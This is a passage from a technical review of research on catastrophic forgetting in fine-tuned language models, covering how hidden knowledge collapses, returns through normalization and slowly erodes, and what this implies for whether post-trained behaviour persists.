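Retraining changes the weights, so a recovery could mean that the model has relearned something. *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* (Atkins and Murre, 1998) distinguishes recovery, which depends on the original learning, from generalization, which would happen without it. Atkins and Murre argue that earlier explanations of effects like Hinton and Plaut's had not separated the two well enough.

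To separate recovered knowledge from new learning, researchers can give the same retraining to a control model that never learned the old material. Suppose retraining raises a fine-tuned model's accuracy from 10% to 70% on items it was not retrained on. If the control's accuracy rises from 0% to 5%, nearly all of the fine-tuned model's gain must come from its original learning. If the control's accuracy rises to 60%, most of that gain could be new learning.

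Other recovery methods need similar controls.

| Evidence of survival | What else could explain it | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Old items improve after retraining on others | The others taught the model what it needed | Retrain a model that never learned the old items |
| A probe reads the old answers | The probe learned the task from general features | Probe a model that never learned the task |
| A new prompt brings back an ability | The prompt gave away the answer | Give the prompt to a model without the ability |
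| An added network restores performance | The ability is in the added network | Attach it to a model without the ability |

*HyperRepair* (2026), for example, generates a small network that attaches to a fine-tuned model. The paper reports that this restores general ability to 93.4% of the original models' average score and keeps 99.5% of the fine-tuned models' average score in their specialist fields. The generator was trained on repairs to other models, so some of the restored ability may come from the added network, and a high score alone can't show how much survived in the model's own weights.

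The biography experiment needs a control less than most, because its facts were arbitrary and a model that had never learned them would score close to zero. Skills and habits are much harder to test this way, because a few examples can teach them from scratch. Ten polite replies can teach a model to answer a new prompt politely, even if it has never been polite before. For the same reason, when Zheng and colleagues trained a model on a series of eight tasks and saw an old skill come back during training on the others, the skill may have been hidden or the model may have relearned it.

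Wang (2025), in *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning*, tries to tell the two kinds of forgetting apart without retraining. Wang's method counts forgetting as true if the model's internal representations of the old task have moved by more than 0.3 on its scale, and as spurious if they have moved less than that but the first token of the answer scores below 0.7 for alignment. But distance is a poor measure of lost information. If all the old representations move a long way together, as in Palit and colleagues' account, they can stay just as distinct from one another and the facts can still be recoverable. A small, localized change could also erase one fact while barely affecting the average distance.

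### Post-trained behaviour may be hidden too

The three stages of the biography experiment resemble the stages of training a chatbot. The biographies correspond to pretraining, the first set of questions to post-training, and the new people to later fine-tuning. After all three stages, the pretrained facts were almost intact, but the model could no longer use most of them as it had learned to in post-training. This looks like a small-scale version of pretraining persistence.

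But Zheng and colleagues tested only whether the facts had survived. The recovery test retrained the model to answer questions about the old people, with enough examples that a model without the skill would probably have learned it from scratch. The original skill may have been erased or, like the facts, hidden. To find out, one could compare how fast the fine-tuned model relearns the skill with how fast the pretrained model, which never had it, learns it.

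Some evidence suggests that post-trained behaviour can also persist after a model stops showing it. Zheng and colleagues found that an assistant which had lost its safety training after a little fine-tuning regained nearly all of it from ten examples of refusals. They think it implausible that so little fine-tuning could undo training on more than 100,000 safety examples, and it seems about as implausible that ten refusals could replace that training. However, refusing is a simple habit, and a model without safety training might learn it almost as fast. Huang and colleagues' results are better evidence, because they show savings, in Ebbinghaus's sense, for behaviour learned in fine-tuning. After the researchers had brought their models back to roughly their original scores, the ones that had received more of the first training relearned it faster.

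If pretrained and post-trained behaviour both survive in the weights, the asymmetry between them may lie in what the model expresses rather than in what it stores. Reversion would then be a change in expression, which a few examples or a different prompt might undo. Claims of unequal loss would also need re-examining, because a test of the model's ordinary replies can't distinguish a behaviour that is gone from one that is inactive. A fair comparison would take a pretrained behaviour and a similar post-trained one, and measure how much less training the model needs to relearn each than a model that never learned it.

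The spurious forgetting account may also come close to restating the puzzle. Much of post-training teaches a model how to use what it already knows, so saying that task alignment is fragile while knowledge is robust is nearly the same as saying that post-training is less durable than pretraining. The theory still has to explain why task alignment is easier to disturb. One possible reason is that task alignment is more exposed to the new data, which is also a possible explanation for the habits that Thede and colleagues' assistants lost.

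## How hidden knowledge returns and how it wears away

Fine-tuning can hide knowledge within a few dozen steps and destroy it over a much longer period. Two papers from late 2026 try to explain both effects. Palit and colleagues studied facts that vanish from a model's answers and then partly return, even though the model trains only on new facts. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how long a model can still interpret a kind of text after it has stopped writing it.

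*Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) drew this distinction earlier. It calls forgetting shallow when only a network's final classifier fails, and deep when the network's internal features no longer separate the old classes. The newer papers add equations for how fast each kind of forgetting happens and when it reverses.

### Facts that come back without replay

Palit and colleagues trained a small transformer on the biographies of 4,000 invented people, divided into sets A and B. For each attribute, such as birthplace, they split the possible answers into two halves, using one for people in A and the other for people in B. Once the model knew all the facts, they fine-tuned it on 500 new people whose answers all came from B's half.

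Recall of set B held up at first and then slowly declined. Recall of set A went through three phases:

- **Collapse.** It fell to 53% by step 30, well before the model had learned the new facts.
- **Recovery.** It rose to 93% as the model learned them.
- **Erosion.** It then declined slowly, to 75%.

The model never saw set A again during fine-tuning, and the facts were arbitrary, so those that returned must have survived the collapse. When the new people's answers came from both halves, there was no collapse, and recall of the old facts was still 94% after 1,000 steps.

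### Why old facts disappear together

To find the cause, Palit and colleagues built a much simpler model, an associative memory, which takes a key (the subject of a fact) and returns a value (the answer). The key for fact i is:

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1−α) eᵢ

Here μ is a unit vector shared by all facts, and eᵢ is a random unit vector specific to fact i. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how similar the keys are. In a sentence such as "The hometown of [name] is [city]", the shared wording corresponds to μ and the name to eᵢ.

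Random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the inner product of two different keys is close to α. The network's first layer turns each key k into a representation h. One gradient step on the new facts moves the representation of an old fact, a, by:

change in hₐ = −η × average over new facts b of (k_b · kₐ) × δ_b ≈ −η × α × average δ

δ_b is the gradient of new fact b's loss with respect to its representation, and η is the learning rate. The inner product k_b · kₐ measures the overlap between inputs, as it did in the linear models. But here it is nearly the same for every pair of facts, so all the old representations move in the same direction, at a speed proportional to α.

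This common shift is harmful because the errors on the new facts all push the model towards the same half of the answers. At the start of fine-tuning, the model's predictions for unfamiliar people are spread over both halves, while the correct answers all lie in one. When the new answers came from both halves, the old representations still moved together, but the shift favoured one half over the other only a tenth as much.

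The model learns what the new facts have in common long before it learns the individual facts. When α is 0.5 and there are 128 new facts, the part common to all the errors enters every representation with a weight of 0.5, while the part specific to one fact enters that fact's representation with a weight of only 1/128.

Suppose the model gives "Boston", the correct answer for an old fact, a score of 5, and the next-best answer, which is in the other half, a score of 2. If the shift adds 4 to every answer in the other half, that answer scores 6 and Boston loses. Boston still has the highest score in its own half, so subtracting 4 from the other half would restore it. Roughly this happened in a simplified transformer with only attention layers. At its lowest point, the model recalled 12% of the facts in set A, but the right answer still ranked first within its half for 86% of the set.

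Subtracting the average change in the scores removed the collapse completely. Applying only that average change produced a shallower collapse. The average change brings many old facts close to failing, and small changes specific to each fact then make them fail.

### How normalization brings them back

Recovery depends on normalization, a standard step in transformers that rescales each representation to a fixed length. As the shared part of a representation grows, normalization makes the individual part smaller. For example, if the individual part has length 1 and the shared part, at right angles to it, has length 2, the individual part is about 45% as long as the whole representation.

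At first this helps with the new facts, because their individual parts still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned who goes with which answer, the individual parts are right and the shift gets in their way. Further training on the new facts then reduces the shift, for old and new facts alike. Palit and colleagues derive the following approximation:

rate of change of s = α√d × σ × (σM_shared − sM_own) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

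Here s is the size of the shift, σ is the size of the individual parts, and d is the number of dimensions. M_shared measures how much the shared direction favours the right answer over the model's current prediction, averaged over the new facts. M_own measures the same thing for the individual parts.

Only the first bracket can change sign. M_shared soon falls to about zero, because the shared direction can identify the right half but not the right answer within it. If s is 2 and σ is 1, the bracket equals +1 while M_own is −0.5, so the shift grows. When M_own reaches +0.5, the bracket equals −1 and the shift shrinks. Without normalization, the M_own term disappears, and in the simple model the old facts never came back.

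If this explanation is right, the turning point should depend on how well the model has learned the new facts, not on how many steps it has taken. Changing the learning rate and batch size moved the turning point from step 34 to as late as step 100, but recall of the new facts at that step was always between 36% and 44%. With 125 new people instead of 500, the turning point came later in learning, when recall of the new facts was 89%. In the simple model, too, the turning point came later in learning when there were fewer new facts.

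Recovery is incomplete for two reasons. The force that undoes the shift weakens as errors on the new facts disappear. The network's last layer also learns to favour the new answers, and later training does not reverse this. Freezing this layer in the simple model raised recovered recall from 56% to 61%.

### What erodes and why

Each old fact also receives its own small pushes from new facts whose individual keys happen to resemble its key. The equation for these pushes has no term that pulls the fact back, so the damage builds up as long as the new facts produce errors. When the simple model got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer for the new fact with the closest key twice as often as the answer for a random new fact.

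Preventing the collapse does little to prevent this erosion. When Palit and colleagues removed the shared direction from every update during training, the collapse disappeared, but after 5,000 steps the simple model recalled 45% of the old facts, compared with 51% without the intervention. Replaying 16 of the 128 old facts raised the lowest point in recall of the others from 17% to 50%, but their final recall only from 54% to 62%. A method that looks effective early in fine-tuning may make little difference by the end.

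Lanzillotta and colleagues found almost the opposite in classifiers, where a little replay prevented deep forgetting but preventing shallow forgetting took much more. The results probably differ because the studies tried to preserve different things. A few replayed examples can help keep a whole class separate from others, but arbitrary facts have nothing in common that replay could protect.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested directly whether resemblance between keys causes forgetting. They taught the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model which countries invented places were in. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. With a million new facts, the realistic names lowered the model's accuracy on facts it already knew by 39 percentage points. The codes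 never lowered it by more than 4 points, although the model learned both sets perfectly.

Forgetting also increased with resemblance. Kaplan and colleagues made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing parts of the realistic names with pieces of code, and taught the model 10,000 facts using each kind.

| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities before fine-tuning | Accuracy lost, in percentage points |
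|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 |

In Kaplan and colleagues' main experiment, which used real facts the model didn't know, accuracy on the old facts fell by about 15 points and then levelled off without recovering. Palit and colleagues' theory offers a possible explanation. The new questions were of the same kinds as the old ones, so the old and new answers probably overlapped, leaving no separate region for a common shift to favour. The training data also included facts the model already knew, which would have worked as replay. On this account, the remaining loss was mostly slow, fact-specific damage.

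### Arbitrary and meaningful facts in a pretrained model

The invented biographies met the conditions for a collapse by design. To see whether a collapse also happens in a model trained on real text, Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B without replay and tested it on 422 facts about companies, citizenship and similar subjects. Before fine-tuning, the model recalled 87% of them.

They used two kinds of new fact in separate runs. One kind gave invented people random employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages. The other matched real products to manufacturers that the model didn't already know. No new answer began with the same token as an old one.

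The theory predicts different results for invented names and products. An invented name gives no information about the correct employer, so the shared direction stops helping once the model favours the right group of answers. The name of a car, however, suggests a carmaker, so for products the shared direction keeps helping with the new facts, and training should not undo the shift.

Recall of the old facts first rose to about 93% in both runs, because training on documents full of facts made the model more likely to continue a sentence with an answer. Recall then fell. In the run with invented people, it partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, then gradually declined. In the run with products, it kept declining even after the model had learned every new fact.

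Palit and colleagues also edited the weights at various points to see whether the old facts were still there. The update to a weight matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each of which responds to one pattern of input by adding one pattern of output. The common shift should be concentrated in the largest piece, called the top singular direction, so they removed that piece from the updates to 112 weight matrices.

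| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled | Old facts after the edit | New facts recalled | New facts after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

The removed piece typically made up only about 15% of an update's squared size. Removing a random piece of the same size made no difference to the old facts, so the choice of piece matters.

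The edit also made the model worse at the new facts, but it did more than undo some of the training. The researchers compared the edited model with an earlier version that recalled as many new facts. In the product run, when both recalled 34% of the new facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old ones and the earlier version recalled 73%.

Recovery doesn't necessarily mean less forgetting overall. At step 400, the model that had partly recovered still recalled fewer old facts than the one that hadn't recovered (38% against 55%). Palit and colleagues point out that they tested only one pretrained model, and that the two kinds of new fact differ in more than whether the subject hints at the answer.

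### A grammar with deleted rules

Luo and colleagues studied a different kind of forgetting, in which fine-tuning leaves something out but adds nothing new. Their data came from an artificial grammar. Each sequence starts as one of 24 symbols. Rules replace that symbol with a pair of symbols, then replace each of those with another pair, and so on for four rounds, which produces 16 tokens. In the main experiments, each symbol had six interchangeable pairs, like synonyms. No pair belonged to two symbols, so the researchers could always work out which rules had produced a sequence.

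They pretrained transformers with 12.6 million weights on the full grammar. Then they deleted three of the six rules for every symbol and fine-tuned the models on sequences from the smaller grammar. They took two main measurements:

- **Generation.** The model wrote sequences, and the researchers counted how often these used a deleted rule. The rate under the full grammar is 50%.
- **Representation.** They replaced one part of a sequence with a deleted synonym and compared the model's representations before and after. A similarity near 1 means that the model still treats the two as equivalent.

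The use of deleted rules quickly fell to almost zero, but the similarity stayed near 1 for orders of magnitude more steps. During that time, the model could still predict how a passage written with deleted rules should continue. When the similarity fell, this ability deteriorated too.

The suppression began with the rules that produce the tokens and reached the top of the hierarchy last. The time it took was roughly proportional to:

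(number of rules kept per symbol)^(level/2)

With three rules kept, suppression at level 4 takes about five times as long as at level 1. Luo and colleagues attribute this to a weaker training signal, since a rule high in the hierarchy has a weaker statistical connection to any one token. They derive the formula from the first gradient step of a linear model with fixed features. They acknowledge that the derivation is justified only at the bottom level, which is also the only level where a linearized version of the trained network matched the real one in their tests.

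### Why the learning rate affects the two stages differently

Luo and colleagues propose that a steady push suppresses the deleted rules, while accumulated noise destroys their representations. The noise arises because each batch of examples gives a slightly different gradient.

Adam, the training method they used, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step. If the steps all point the same way, the weight moves a distance of η × t in t steps. If their directions are random, they partly cancel and the distance grows only as η × √t. Moving a distance D therefore takes:

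t = D/η with a steady push

t = (D/η)² with random noise

If D is 0.01 and the learning rate η is 0.0001, a steady push takes 100 steps and noise takes 10,000. If η is ten times smaller, a steady push takes 1,000 steps and noise takes a million. Suppression therefore takes ten times as long, and the loss of representations takes a hundred times as long.

The models followed both laws closely at three learning rates spanning a tenfold range. In another test, the researchers changed the loss so that training stopped pushing a token down once it was about 3,000 times less likely than the top choice. Suppression levelled off, but the representations deteriorated on the same schedule as before, so continued suppression did not cause the deterioration.

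Pulling the weights gently towards their pretrained values delayed the loss of representations, and a stronger pull prevented it, without slowing the suppression. Strong enough weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, could speed up the loss of representations.

Intact representations didn't make the old behaviour easy to trigger. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan had recovered suppressed abilities in language models by changing the prompt. But when Luo and colleagues gave their fine-tuned models half a sequence containing deleted rules, the models completed it almost entirely with the kept rules.

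Relearning times were also an imperfect guide to what had survived. In the one run tested, a model fine-tuned for a moderate time relearned the deleted rules at levels 2 to 4 faster than an untrained model learned them. At level 1 it was slower than an untrained model, although its representations were still intact, because it first had to undo the suppression. Someone using a test based on Ebbinghaus's savings would wrongly conclude that nothing was left at that level.

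### From the grammar to French and Python

To test the idea on natural language, Luo and colleagues pretrained a model with 34 million weights on documents that switched at random between English and French sentences, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model had almost stopped writing French long before step 100 of fine-tuning.

One test of the model's French compared its representations of normal sentences with those of the same sentences with the words shuffled. The two became much more alike only after step 100, a sign that the model was losing information about how French words fit together. Before then, French text had helped the model predict the next English sentence about as much as English text did, but by the end of fine-tuning it gave almost no help.

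The researchers also retrained the model on bilingual text. Starting from step 100 of the English stage, it recovered its French almost immediately, but from step 1,000 onwards it took almost as long as a model that had only ever learned English. The pattern was similar when they fine-tuned on French instead, and when they used Turkish in place of French.

The gap between the two stages was much narrower than in the grammar. One hundred steps covered about 3.3 million tokens, a thousandth of the pretraining data. All these runs also used the same fine-tuning learning rate, so they don't show whether noise caused the slow loss here too.

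The evidence from larger models is weaker. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights on Python files that all used one style of indentation or one way of inserting values into text. They saw a similar separation between the two stages only in some cases.

### Two explanations of slow loss

Both papers describe a fast change followed by a slow one, but they mean different things by each.

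| | Palit and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fast change | The model can no longer retrieve old facts | The model stops using deleted rules |
| Does it reverse during the same fine-tuning? | Partly, if the common shift stops helping | No |
| Slow change | Old facts drift towards the answers of similar new ones | The model stops treating deleted and kept rules as equivalent |
| Proposed cause | Overlap between individual keys | Noise from differences between batches |
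| Effect of a tenfold lower learning rate on the time it takes | Ten times as long, in theory | A hundred times as long |

Each explanation of slow loss could be right in its own setting. Palit and colleagues' model was learning new facts that interfered with old ones, so the gradient would have done damage even without noise. Luo and colleagues gave their model nothing new to learn, and assume that the average gradient neither harms nor protects the representations of deleted rules. They also trained for up to 10 million steps, whereas the biography experiment lasted 1,200. Repeating the biography experiment at several learning rates would help show whether noise contributes to the loss there too.

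Pulling weights back towards earlier values had effects that fit this division. In the grammar, it preserved representations without weakening the suppression. When Kaplan and colleagues tried something similar, a pull strong enough to reduce forgetting also made the model worse at learning the new facts. That makes sense if most of the damage in their experiment came from the same weight changes that stored those facts.

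Kaplan and colleagues reduced forgetting from about 15 percentage points to 2 by using self-distillation, which penalises the model when its outputs differ from those of an earlier copy of itself. The model still learned nearly as many new facts.

*Forgetting in Language Models* supports parts of Luo and colleagues' theory. It found that halving an already low learning rate doubles the number of steps, as the theory predicts for a steady push. But halving the rate didn't reduce forgetting any further, so noise can't have caused all of the forgetting.

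The two laws also predict that a lower learning rate does less damage when models learn the new task equally well. The number of steps needed, t, is proportional to 1/η, so the distance that noise moves the weights, η × √t, is proportional to √η. A rate ten times smaller should cut that distance by a factor of about three. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) found a difference in the predicted direction in four models with about a billion weights each. At the same training loss, higher learning rates left the models with worse general abilities and representations further from the original ones.

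However, most of that difference in representations arose early in fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues attribute it to the effect of individual steps. Doubling the size of a step moves the representations roughly twice as far but lowers the training loss by less than twice as much. Their results therefore support the advice to use a low learning rate, but they don't show that slow, accumulated noise is the reason.

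### Where post-training might stop

These accounts suggest that pretrained behaviour can survive post-training meant to replace it if the post-training lasts long enough to suppress the behaviour but not long enough to destroy the representations behind it. Later training can then bring the behaviour back. Low learning rates would make this more likely, because they lengthen the slow stage more than the fast one. Luo and colleagues think models with recoverable abilities are in this intermediate state.

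This is still an inference for a finished assistant. The bilingual model began to lose its French after further training on a thousandth as many tokens as in its pretraining. Supervised post-training of the 13-billion-weight OLMo 2 used roughly one five-thousandth as many tokens as its pretraining, so by that measure it would have ended before the slow loss began. But the number of steps and the learning rate matter more than the share of tokens, and OLMo 2 is hundreds of times larger than the bilingual model. Reinforcement learning would also add steps, and Luo and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning.

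Post-training may also produce a common shift that doesn't reverse. Its examples share features such as a helpful tone and a question-and-answer format, which remain useful however much the model has learned. Like the products that hinted at their manufacturers, these features would make training less likely to reverse the shift. Later fine-tuning with a different style could then replace this shift with its own, which might uncover some pretrained behaviour and hide what the assistant had learned.

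Neither mechanism favours pretraining as such, since later fine-tuning could hide post-trained behaviour in the same way. For facts, though, Kaplan and colleagues' theory suggests one possible advantage for pretraining. In their approximation, the chance of forgetting a fact falls as this ratio rises:

margin / (η × √(S/d))

The margin is the right answer's score before fine-tuning minus the highest score of any wrong answer, d is the number of dimensions, and S is the sum of the squared overlaps between the old fact's key and each new fact's key. A fact with twice the margin can withstand four times as large an S. If thousands of repetitions in pretraining produce larger margins than a few examples in post-training, pretrained facts should erode more slowly. Kaplan and colleagues didn't compare facts from the two stages.

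The experiments also provide little evidence about reversion. The bilingual model relearned French from text that contained French, which is replay. In Palit and colleagues' work, old facts returned without replay, but they recovered during the same round of fine-tuning that had damaged them, with no post-training stage in between.

Neither study followed a model through pretraining, post-training and later fine-tuning, and neither tested values. An experiment could do both by post-training a model against a value it had learned in pretraining, fine-tuning it on unrelated data, and then removing the top singular direction from the fine-tuning updates. If the post-trained value came back, the fine-tuning had hidden it. If it didn't, the value might have eroded, or the fine-tuning might have hidden it in a way this edit can't undo.
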